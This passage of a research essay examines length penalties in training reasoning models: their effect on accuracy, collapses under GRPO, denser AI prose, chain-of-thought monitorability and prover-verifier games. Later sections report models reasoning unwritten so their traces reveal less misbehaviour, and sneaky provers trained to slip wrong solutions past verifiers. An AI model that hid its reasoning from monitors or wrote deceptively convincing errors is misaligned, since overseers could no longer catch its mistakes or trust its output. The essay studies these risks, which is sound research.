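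They also tested GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, on inputs of up to 101 items. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy fell towards chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and its token use rose roughly in proportion to the input. On two of the tasks, allowing only 50 or 100 words of visible reasoning recovered part of the lost accuracy, and 200 words recovered nearly all of it. The model's own traces were often longer than necessary, but it failed when they were cut too far.

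Extra tokens help only if they contribute to solving the problem. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compared short and long answers that followed the same plan, using 25 models. For many models, the extra length made almost no difference. Where it did help, the benefit came from checking steps, and filler of the same length gave no benefit.

A penalty on the finished output alone need not reduce a model's ability, because the model can still reason at any length and then write up the result briefly. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) found that switching on reasoning hardly changed the median length of the final answer in the larger Qwen3 models. In *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026), researchers gave a model the correct answer, asked for a concise derivation, and discarded the reasoning trace, which left a compact series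 of steps.

The training experiments below mostly penalise the whole text because their purpose is to save computing time. The final output is usually just a number or a short expression, so nearly all the tokens saved come from the trace. The accuracy losses in these experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much penalising only finished proofs or programs would reduce accuracy.

### The price of a token

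The definition of necessary complexity as a minimum doesn't suit traces, because a lucky guess can give a correct numerical answer with no trace at all. It is more useful to ask how the chance of a correct answer changes with trace length.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, give the common form of the reward. A correct answer of length *l* scores 1 − γ*l*, and a wrong answer scores 0. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* when it writes *l* tokens, its expected reward is

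*p* × (1 − γ*l*)

Suppose a model solves a hard problem 30 percent of the time with 1,000 tokens and 50 percent of the time with 5,000. It solves an easy problem 95 percent of the time at either length.

| Problem and length | Chance of success | Reward at γ = 0.0001 | Reward at γ = 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1,000 tokens | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.285 |
| Hard, 5,000 tokens | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
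| Easy, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.903 |
| Easy, 5,000 tokens | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.713 |

On the easy problem the short answer wins at any positive γ, which is what a trainer wants. On the hard problem, the larger γ makes training favour the method that fails more often, and the smaller γ reverses this. The two methods earn the same reward when γ is 1/11,000. More generally, the longer method wins only if

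γ < (*p*₂ − *p*₁)/(*p*₂*l*₂ − *p*₁*l*₁)

where *p*₁ and *l*₁ belong to the shorter method and *p*₂ and *l*₂ to the longer one.

The additional 4,000 tokens contribute equally to solving the hard problem at both values of γ. The penalty sets how much length counts against accuracy, and the trainer chooses that rate without knowing what the tokens contribute. At γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of more than 10,000 tokens scores below a wrong one. One small model that Peng and colleagues trained started at an average of about 12,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

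### Fixing the accuracy instead

A trainer can avoid choosing a price by minimising length subject to a required accuracy:

minimise *L* subject to *R*(*L*) ≥ *C*

Here *L* is the number of tokens allowed, *R*(*L*) is the model's accuracy within that limit, and *C* is the accuracy it must reach. If *C* is 0.5 for the hard problem above, only the 5,000-token method reaches it. If *C* is 0.95 for the easy problem, the 1,000-token method is selected. This comes closer to removing only what isn't needed, although someone still has to choose *C*.

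Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization*, start from the standard way of solving such problems, which is to minimise

*L* + λ(*C* − *R*(*L*))

and raise λ whenever accuracy is too low. An exchange rate is still present, but it now adjusts until the model meets the requirement. In practice they use a simpler rule. Each question starts with a budget of 16,000 tokens. If the model solved it in at least 80 percent of its latest attempts, the budget falls by the gap between the longest and the median correct answer. Otherwise the budget returns to 16,000.

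A model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 65 percent fewer tokens after this training, and its accuracy rose by an average of 15 percent across five benchmarks. Some of that gain would probably have come without the shorter budgets. Peng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for correctness alone raised the same model's average accuracy from 65.0 to 68.1 percent on a partly different set of benchmarks.

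Rewarding a model for hitting an exact length is a poor substitute. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a product recommendation system, points out that a model can fill a prescribed token count with repetition. It adds that length alone is ambiguous, because a short trace may mean that the answer was obvious or that the model guessed.

### Token complexity

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to measure how many tokens each question needs. They gave five models questions from three mathematics benchmarks with 31 prompts, such as "be concise", "only use numbers or equations", and limits on words or steps. On one benchmark, GPT-4o got 81 percent right with an average of 586 tokens when told to think step by step. It got 79 percent with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar, and 42 percent with 10 tokens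 when told to give only the answer.

For most questions they found a threshold, which they call the *token complexity*, that is specific to the question and the model. The model answers correctly when its response has at least that many tokens and incorrectly when it has fewer. On one question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded with nearly every prompt that produced more than about 53 tokens and failed with those that produced fewer.

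The threshold rule classified about 90 to 97 percent of answers correctly, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures are somewhat inflated because Lee, Che and Peng chose each threshold to fit the same 31 answers it then classified. The rule perfectly fits any question that a model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the effect of length.

The paper reports that asking a model to be concise shortened its responses by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4, while giving every question exactly its threshold would shorten them by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2, although the full results include one possible saving of only 2.6. Nobody could reach these limits in practice, because the calculation assumes that every threshold is known in advance and that the model writes nothing for questions it can't solve.

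The threshold depends on the model as well as the question. On a set of school-level problems, the average threshold was 42.4 tokens for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 17.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although their accuracy was similar, at 95 and 97 percent. All five models date from 2024, so the numbers can't be used to estimate what current models need.

Training can also change how accurate a model is at a given response length. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) compared a small model before and after reinforcement learning, using several methods to vary the untrained model's response length. At equal lengths, the trained model was 7 to 14 percentage points more accurate. Some of the length that was necessary before training may therefore be unnecessary afterwards.

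### How plain penalties make training collapse

Simple length penalties have often reduced accuracy much more than the exchange rate would suggest. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B under 11 rewards while keeping everything else the same. The table shows results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Average tokens |
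|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Reward for correctness only | 88.8% | 4,091 |
| Plain length penalty, after 400 steps | 86.8% | 3,279 |
| Plain length penalty, after 1,200 steps | 68.0% | 561 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Bonus for short correct answers, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| Adaptive bonus | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The plain penalty lowered accuracy by only 2 points in the first 400 steps, while length fell by 41 percent. Most of the accuracy loss came later. All eight configurations in which the reward for wrong answers varied continuously with length eventually collapsed, meaning accuracy and length fell sharply and stayed low. This happened even when the length term for wrong answers was one-thirtieth the size of the bonus for short correct ones.

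*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* traces the problem to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It draws several answers to the same question and reinforces each according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

Suppose both answers in a group of two are wrong, with lengths of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. The rewards are −0.010 and −0.011, their mean is −0.0105, and their standard deviation is 0.0005. The shorter answer therefore has an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1. If the penalty were 100 times larger, the advantages would be the same. So when every answer in a group is wrong, even a tiny penalty pushes the model firmly towards shorter wrong answers.

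A group of correct answers has a similar problem if the reward includes a bonus for brevity. That may explain why one of the two runs that rewarded short correct answers also collapsed. Two runs are too few to tell how often this would happen.

The adaptive version applies a length term only to correct answers. It compares each one's length with a moving average for recent correct answers, and weakens the length bonus whenever accuracy drops by more than a set amount. It used 62 percent fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Training for correctness alone cut tokens by 26 percent, so not all of that saving required a length term.

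Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, found similar collapses with two published length rewards. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with these rewards averaged 33.7 and 35.9 percent accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 39.3 percent under a reward for correctness alone. On one simple inequality, the model trained with one of the length rewards printed only the boxed final answer. With the same reward, a version of Llama 3.1 averaged nine tokens per response, and its accuracy dropped from 15.9 to 9.5 percent.

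Responses can collapse even without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), responses shrank almost to nothing under GRPO with no penalty. Also rewarding good intermediate steps prevented this. Removing the length penalty from the paper's full method made responses grow without limit.

Better training methods can also recover lost accuracy without a more elaborate penalty. *DLER* (2025) uses a simple penalty, cutting off responses that exceed a length limit, and changes how training normalises rewards, updates the model and selects questions. On a competition benchmark, this combination recovered all the accuracy that a 7-billion-parameter model had lost under a plainer training method.

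### Adjusting the penalty to the problem

A single γ applies the same penalty to difficult and easy questions. *PACE* (Feng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a uniform penalty shortened a trace from 258 tokens to 28 and made the answer wrong. During training with a uniform penalty, accuracy stayed high on questions the model usually solved but fell sharply on the others.

Peng and colleagues identify another problem that arises when training compares each reward with the group average. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, all 4 are 4,000 tokens long, and γ is 0.0001. Each correct answer scores 0.6 and the group average is 0.15, so a correct answer is 0.45 above average, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. The penalty removes 0.3 even though all the correct answers are the same length. This weakens the incentive to solve the problem in training methods that use the difference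 directly. GRPO also divides the difference by the standard deviation, which the penalty has shrunk in the same proportion, so the loss cancels out in this example.

Their remedy is to compare a correct answer's length only with those of other correct answers, and to multiply the length term by the share of attempts that succeed. Applied to the earlier example, a success rate of 0.5 would lower γ from 0.0001 to 0.00005, which is enough to make the 5,000-token method win. Feng and colleagues use a steeper rule. For a success rate ρ, they multiply the penalty by

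1 − cos(πρ/2)

This is 1 for a question the model always solves, 0.29 for one it solves half the time, and 0.08 for one it solves a quarter of the time. They also protect the start of the trace. At first, the original model writes up to the first 512 tokens of each trace, and the model in training continues from there. This protected part shrinks to zero over 100 training steps.

Feng and colleagues cut average length across four benchmarks by 55.7 percent on a 7-billion-parameter model, while accuracy went from 68.9 to 69.5 percent. Peng and colleagues used a weaker model and cut average length by about a fifth compared with reinforcement learning without a penalty, while accuracy stayed at about 68 percent.

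In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the plain penalty reduced accuracy most on the easiest benchmark. Accuracy fell from 85.1 to 76.1 percent on school-level problems, but only from 25.0 to 23.3 percent on the 2025 AIME. This is probably because the penalty removed nearly four-fifths of the tokens from answers to the school problems and less than a tenth from answers to the AIME problems. Easy questions need fewer tokens, but a strong enough penalty can remove some of the tokens they do need.

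A low success rate is also an imperfect sign that a question needs a long trace. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that length mattered mainly for questions a model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. On these, accuracy was highest when answers were close to the average length of the correct ones. On the hardest questions, longer answers were hardly better than short ones, so relaxing the penalty there mostly makes wrong answers longer.

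When He and colleagues trained models with a reward for short answers, accuracy rose on some partly solvable questions as the traces shrank. But with continued training, one model's responses became longer again, mainly because its wrong answers got longer. The researchers suspect that the model had become less able to complete a valid solution.

One proposed method tests the effect of length separately for each question. During training, it splits the model's attempts into a shorter and a longer half and compares their accuracy. The reward then favours shorter or longer answers, depending on which half was more accurate. If the halves tie, length has no effect on the reward. Compared with ordinary GRPO, this lowered token use by up to 37 percent and raised accuracy by up to 4 percentage points.

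The test comes closer than a fixed length penalty to measuring whether tokens are useful, but it relies on a correlation. A model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem, in which case shortening the trace would not correct the answer.

### Reasoning past the right answer

*Overthinking* is reasoning that continues after the model has reasoned enough to answer correctly. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured it by cutting reasoning traces after each step and forcing the model to answer at that point. They call the extra reasoning *verbose* if the final answer is still right and *harmful* if the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

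The researchers tested five models on questions that combine text and images. Stopping at the first point where the forced answer was correct would have raised accuracy for every model on every benchmark. For example, MM-Eureka would have gone from 76.4 to 86.0 percent on one benchmark and from 48.2 to 59.5 percent on another. They found similar effects in text-only models.

Nobody can use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the correct answer. It also counts any lucky guess along the way as a success. But guessing seems unlikely to explain most of the effect, because Caldarella and colleagues found harmful overthinking in only 11 percent of multiple-choice cases, where guessing is easiest, compared with 24 percent of free-form cases.

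This helps explain how some training methods can shorten traces and raise accuracy together. But shortening traces doesn't reliably remove the harmful part. In these tests, methods that stop reasoning early reduced verbose overthinking by up to half, yet the models still abandoned correct answers. The methods cut steps without detecting which ones would lead the model to a wrong answer.

### Penalising something other than tokens

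A token penalty can also change how a model divides up its reasoning. In *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping*, Song, Wei and colleagues (2025) counted the steps in reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model. Without a penalty, the model wrote about 27 steps per trace. Two token-based penalties raised the count to 52 and 142 steps, most of them very short, and slightly lowered accuracy. The second penalty also made the traces 43 percent longer overall.

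Song and colleagues instead penalised the number of steps, with a heavier penalty on short steps. The model then wrote 21 steps and kept its accuracy. The method avoided the fragmented traces but removed little surplus, because total length fell by only 1 percent, or 6 percent under GRPO.

*Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) adds a penalty only when a correct answer is longer than an efficient correct answer from the same group. The penalty applies only to tokens beyond that reference length where the model was uncertain what to write next. This spares the earlier steps, although some of the extra steps may be among them.

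Wang and colleagues trained a separate model to score conciseness by detecting repetition, irrelevant steps and wordiness. The score counts only if the answer is correct, and it has less weight on harder questions. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 39.3 to 42.5 percent and responses became 20 percent shorter. Unlike a token count, such a score can distinguish a repeated calculation from a new one. But it relies on another language model to identify irrelevant steps, and the model being trained may have needed those steps to solve the problem.

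### Losses that remain

Much of the accuracy lost in these experiments was avoidable. Qwen3-1.7B lost about 21 points under the plain penalty but less than half a point under the adaptive bonus, which still removed most of the tokens. The difference comes from how the reward treats wrong answers, how the algorithm normalises the reward, and when the pressure to shorten outputs eases.

The adaptive bonus may reduce accuracy on harder questions, even though the average doesn't show it. On the most difficult of the five levels in MATH-500, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent as traces shrank by half, but the difference is only about five problems and could be chance. On a larger set of 1,324 hard problems, accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.1 percent with 56 percent fewer tokens. These results don't show that a careful penalty must reduce accuracy on hard problems at this degree of compression.

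A large enough length penalty will reduce accuracy however well the algorithm handles the reward, because training will shorten traces even when the extra length improves the chance of success. A fixed token limit has the same problem. Tomlinson and colleagues proved bounds implying that, for a model with the bottleneck they describe, any such limit will fail on some tasks once the input is large enough.

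The models in these training experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and most had fewer than 8 billion. Much larger models may need fewer written steps for the same problems, but they are also used on harder problems, so the experiments can't show how strong a length penalty could be without reducing the larger models' accuracy.

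## Whether shorter outputs are easier to understand

People want simpler outputs in order to understand them, so a length penalty that doesn't reduce accuracy helps only if shorter text is also clearer. Wilson's program is a case where the shortest code is the hardest to read. Recent research suggests that shorter prose can also be harder to read.

### Dense writing in recent models

*Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) measured how often AI models use features of English that earlier experiments had linked to difficult reading. The table gives examples from the models' writing, each with a fuller wording.

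| Feature | Example | Fuller wording |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause without "that" | the job you hate | the job that you hate |
| Three or more nouns in a row | horror movie soundtrack generator | something that generates soundtracks for horror movies |
| Noun used as a verb | calendar it | put it on the calendar |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally takes a living one | this asymmetry bites | this asymmetry causes a problem |
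| Rare word pair | verified red | confirmed to fail |

Each short form saves words but gives the reader more to work out. In a row of nouns, for example, the reader has to decide which ones belong together. The headline "Squad Helps Dog Bite Victim" can mean that the squad helped a dog bite someone. Clark and colleagues also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a subject and its verb, because readers have to remember the first word until they reach the second.

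The study covered nine large models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, and five small open models. It used 120 chats with a simulated user, 45 sessions in which models fixed bugs in real software, and 980 essays on school assignments. The small models did no coding sessions, and two of them wrote only essays.

One comparison was with human writing: subtitles for the chats, StackExchange posts for the coding sessions, and 2,934 highly rated student essays. The other was with *round-trip translations*, which Clark and colleagues made by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back. This keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. If a feature becomes rarer after the round trip, the model probably used it where another wording would have expressed the same thing.

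In all three settings, nearly all the large models used more rare word pairs than the round-trip versions did. Most also used more nouns as verbs and more inanimate subjects. They used more relative clauses without "that" and fewer with it, which suggests that they tend to leave out optional words. In chat and coding, they also tended to stack more nouns and put linked words further apart. The differences were smaller in the essays, perhaps because long conversations encourage compression.

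The translator alone seems unlikely to explain the results for the large models. A translator tends to choose common wordings, so round-trip translation could make almost any text look plainer, but the text of the two Llama models, which are older and smaller, changed little.

All nine large models also used rare word pairs and inanimate subjects more often than the human writers did. This result comes only from the essays, because there were no human figures for these features in chat or coding. The essay writers were in grades 6 to 12, and adult experts may write more densely.

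In the Olmo 3 family, the effects grew with each stage of training. They were small in the basic version and larger in the version trained to follow instructions. In the version trained to reason, they were as large as in the frontier models. Llama showed little effect in either its basic or instruction-trained version, and the study included no Llama model trained to reason. Newer models aren't always denser. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparison doesn't show which change in training was responsible.

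### Training a model to leave words out

Clark and colleagues suspect that the dense style comes from training on mathematics and code, which rewards correct answers whether or not anyone can follow them. If training also penalizes length, it can encourage the model to compress its wording. They couldn't retrain the large models, so they tested the idea on a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

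The model had to turn records of events into sentences. A record might list "mail" as the event, "he" as the person acting, "a book" as the thing and "the kids" as the recipients. "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are both correct. The reward for a sentence *y* was

*R*(*y*) = *c*(*y*) *f*(*y*) − λ|*y*|

Here *c*(*y*) is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly, *f*(*y*) is 1 if it has the right format, and each is 0 otherwise. |*y*| is the length in tokens, and λ was 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. This acceptance test does not distinguish "knew the answer was wrong" from "knew that the answer was wrong", so the word "that" counts as gratuitous.

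Half of the 24 training runs also had a term that penalised the model for moving away from its original word probabilities. If β is the strength of this term and two correct sentences *s* and *l* differ by Δ tokens, with *s* the shorter, the best possible policy satisfies

ln [π\*(*s*)/π\*(*l*)] = ln [π₀(*s*)/π₀(*l*)] + λΔ/β

where π₀ gives the original model's probabilities and π\* the new ones. Suppose the original model chooses each sentence half the time, Δ is 1 and β is 0.04, the value in the experiment. At λ = 0.01 the model should choose the shorter sentence 56 percent of the time, and at λ = 0.1 about 92 percent. As β approaches zero, the last term grows without limit, so even a tiny penalty should eventually eliminate the longer sentence.

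The experimental results matched this. Without the restraining term, the model chose the shorter form more than 98 percent of the time in both "that" constructions it was trained on, at every λ above zero. The GRPO flaw described earlier, which magnifies small length differences, can't explain this, because Clark and colleagues did not divide by the standard deviation. With the restraining term, the preference for short forms grew more gradually as λ rose.

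The habit also spread to some constructions that the model had not practised:

| Construction | Short form | Long form | Effect of the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective with "that" | sure it was safe | sure that it was safe | More short forms |
| "So that" | spoke up so she could hear | spoke up so that she could hear | More short forms |
| Possessive | the ship's captain | the captain of the ship | More short forms, but only without the restraining term |
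| "All of" | all the plates | all of the plates | Already almost always short |
| Active or passive | a dog chased her | she was chased by a dog | None |
| "In order to" | stopped to rest | stopped in order to rest | None |

A model might stop varying its wording for reasons other than the penalty. With neither the penalty nor the restraining term, the share of short forms ranged from 0 to 100 percent across runs. The penalty made all the runs settle on the short form.

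The second study is a small experiment on one model, in English only, with single-sentence outputs. It shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar, but it doesn't show that the penalties used on frontier models produced the style found in the first study. Neither study tested whether people understood the text. Some of the short forms are probably no harder to read. For example, "all the plates" is as clear as "all of the plates", and "a dog chased her" may be easier than the passive version.

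### Why an optional word can help

People choose between the two forms of such pairs depending on context. One explanation is *uniform information density*, the idea that speakers spread information evenly over a sentence so that no word overloads the listener. Including or omitting an optional word is one way to do this.

A word's information is its code length in bits. Suppose one verb introduces a clause one time in eight, and one in 16 of those clauses begins with "they". Assume also that "that" and "they" can follow the verb only at the start of such a clause. If a writer always omits "that", "they" has a probability of 1/128 and carries 7 bits, because it tells the reader both that a clause has started and what its first word is. If the writer always includes "that", it carries 3 of those bits and "they" carries the other 4.

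The extra word leaves the total at 7 bits but lowers the most information carried by any one word from 7 bits to 4. A penalty on tokens favours omitting the word, and a penalty on total code length is the same for both versions, so neither penalty rewards spreading the information more evenly.

Evidence from human speech fits this account. Clark and colleagues cite studies in which people were more likely to include "that" when the words after it were hard to predict. A model that always omits "that" no longer makes this adjustment. It also has less need to, because it can look back over its whole context, while human memory fades with distance.

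A rival explanation is that speakers choose whichever form lets them say the words that come to mind first. On this view, "that" gives a speaker time to find the next word, and its benefit to the listener may be incidental. Another study that Clark and colleagues cite found that the time spent reading a word rises in proportion to its information, which is the logarithm of its improbability. Seven bits should then take about as long to read in one word as in two, which complicates the case for spreading information evenly. If spreading it out helps, it more likely prevents misunderstandings than speeds up reading. Uniform information density is therefore a reason to expect some redundancy to be useful, but we can't use it to tell which optional words a particular reader needs.

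### Shorter reasoning traces

Developers use people and other AI models to check reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. An earlier paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), warned that scaling up reinforcement learning could make reasoning drift away from legible text.

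A model that has to write down its intermediate steps exposes at least some of its reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing anything. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, without written working OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

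OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the improvement in unwritten reasoning to better text prediction by the base model and to some changes in architecture. It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can make models better at controlling what they write in their traces. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's traces contain less evidence of its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

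A short reasoning trace can mean that the problem was easy or that the model did most of its reasoning without writing it down. A length penalty rewards both equally. As models get better at unwritten reasoning, they need fewer tokens to reach the answer, and a penalty may remove steps that only a reader needs.

There is little direct evidence on whether length penalties make outputs easier to understand, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. However, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studied models that pass each token through the same layers several times, found no significant correlation between changes in trace length and changes in monitorability across 32 comparisons. Trace length stayed fairly stable on most of its tasks, so the result is only weak evidence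 about penalties that shorten traces sharply.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether reasoning traces are useful to weaker models. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 models, gave the opening part of each to two small language models, and recorded how often they then reached the right answer. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 and wrote the fourth-shortest traces, but its traces ranked 11th in how much they helped the small models. OpenReasoning-32B wrote the longest traces, at an average of 5,716 tokens, and ranked second. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest, at 686 tokens, and ranked seventh.

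Half of a long trace contains far more text than half of a short one, which gives long traces an advantage in this test. The ranking stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so length doesn't fully explain it. They also cite research in which wordiness made traces worse for weak monitors and more mentally demanding for human readers. The 12 models differ in many ways besides length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a penalty.

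In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps with a penalty on answers longer than their group's median, applied only when every answer in the group was correct. Another language model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 on two scales from *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025): *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the output. The monitorability score is the square root of the two ratings' product.

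| Questions | Median tokens | Coverage | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 881 → 261 | 3.67 → 3.24 | 3.79 → 3.48 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 2,646 → 1,255 | 3.78 → 3.41 | 3.87 → 3.63 |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | 258 → 89 | 3.93 → 3.79 | 3.96 → 3.87 |

Monitorability fell on all three sets of questions, mainly because the outputs left out steps. On the science questions, the scores after training imply an average legibility of at least 3.48²/3.24, or about 3.74. Legibility can't have been above 4 before training, so it fell by at most 0.26 points, while coverage fell by more than 0.4. The remaining sentences were still fairly easy to follow.

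One shortened trace concerns a hydrogen atom that drops to its lowest state in two jumps. The trace includes the rule that allows three intermediate states, but then covers only one and assigns it a probability of 1. A reader can follow every sentence without learning why the other two are missing. Accuracy also fell, so some of the missing steps had probably helped the model too.

The declines in the ratings are modest for such large cuts in length. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model that wrote the shortened traces to write ones more informative about its final output. On the science questions, this raised the median length from 261 tokens to 384 and recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability. Rewarding the model for every extra token raised monitorability slightly more, but the traces averaged 754 tokens instead of 515. Most, but not all, of the text the penalty removed was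 therefore unnecessary for the judge as well as for the model. No human readers rated these traces, and a language model may fill in a missing step more easily than a person would.

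## Rewarding outputs that are easy to check

A length penalty discourages steps that readers need as well as steps that nobody needs. Trainers could instead penalise *W*(*y*), the work a checker must do to decide whether an output *y* is correct, so that the reward becomes *p*(*y*) − λ*W*(*y*). Including a step that the checker would otherwise have to work out can then raise the reward, even though it makes the output longer.

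*W* is hard to measure directly, so researchers choose a weak checker and reward the model for correct outputs that the checker accepts. The checker should be weaker than the model because it stands in for people who couldn't have found the answer themselves.

### Completeness and soundness

Lean's kernel almost never misjudges a proof, but a person or a small language model reading prose can reject good arguments and accept bad ones. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) therefore defines *checkability* by two conditions. A *prover* π writes a solution π(*x*) to each problem *x*, and a *verifier* *v* returns 1 to accept the solution or 0 to reject it.

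- *Completeness*: for every problem *x*, π(*x*) is correct and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- *Soundness*: for every prover π′ of the same kind as π and every *x*, if π′(*x*) is incorrect, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

Neither condition is enough alone. A verifier can meet the first by accepting everything, if the prover is always right, and the second by rejecting everything. Soundness covers only provers from the same family of models, so a stronger model might still fool the verifier. Since no neural network meets either condition perfectly, Kirchner and colleagues look for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that withstands a limited set of attacks.

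Kirchner and colleagues adapted their training method from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), which proved that the game has dysfunctional solutions if the prover moves first. If the verifier moves first, it has to commit to a standard that holds up against whatever the prover writes next. Kirchner and colleagues proved that in their version, where the verifier moves first, the equilibria are exactly the cases that satisfy completeness and soundness. Their proof assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions, but real models can't represent every such function.

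### How the game works

The experiment used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, now several generations old. The verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Both worked on grade-school word problems with known answers, and they never trained on the same problem. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier trains on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems and learns to give the correct ones higher scores. At first these solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions by the provers of earlier rounds.
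2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning. For each problem, a prompt assigns it one of two roles at random. In the *helpful* role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role for incorrect solutions that do so.
3. The researchers reset both models to their original weights and add the new solutions to the verifier's training data. Nothing else carries over.

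The reward depends on how a solution's score compares with the average for its group. The table shows an invented group of four.

| Score relative to average | Solution | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Correct | 2 | −2 |
| +0.5 | Incorrect | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| −0.5 | Correct | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Incorrect | −1 | −1 |

Every solution with a below-average score earns −1, right or wrong. So in the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution can earn less than a mildly convincing wrong one.

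Kirchner and colleagues also tried, for the helpful role, a reward that always ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, but training went worse. They suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions came to differ in style, so the verifier could learn to recognise style instead of errors. A very small classifier could tell the two kinds of solution apart throughout training with this reward, but did no better than chance by the last round with the reward in the table.

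The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. An early one stated that three hours is 150 minutes and then that 150 − 110 is 33. A later one answered a problem about two flatmates who share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint that costs $50 a gallon and covers 400 square feet per gallon. They need 2.875 gallons, so they must buy three and pay $75 each. The sneaky solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 and reasoned correctly from there, rounding up to four gallons and concluding that each pays $100.

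The verifier's size also mattered. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive filler. When it had as much compute as the prover, it didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a similar model.

### Tests with people

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, giving them 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, they had 15,983 judgements.

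For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimised ones. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the original model's, and the helpful prover solved considerably more problems.

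The game did not make solutions shorter. In an example from OpenAI's summary, the original model solved an arithmetic problem about three people's ages in two sentences. After five rounds, the helpful prover used nine, several of which only announced the next step. The reward did not discourage such padding as long as the verifier still accepted the solution.

The human results are weaker evidence about soundness. In the main study, all the wrong solutions were honest mistakes. Only a pilot with 10 people included sneaky solutions, and their accuracy in judging these fell over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

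### The legibility tax

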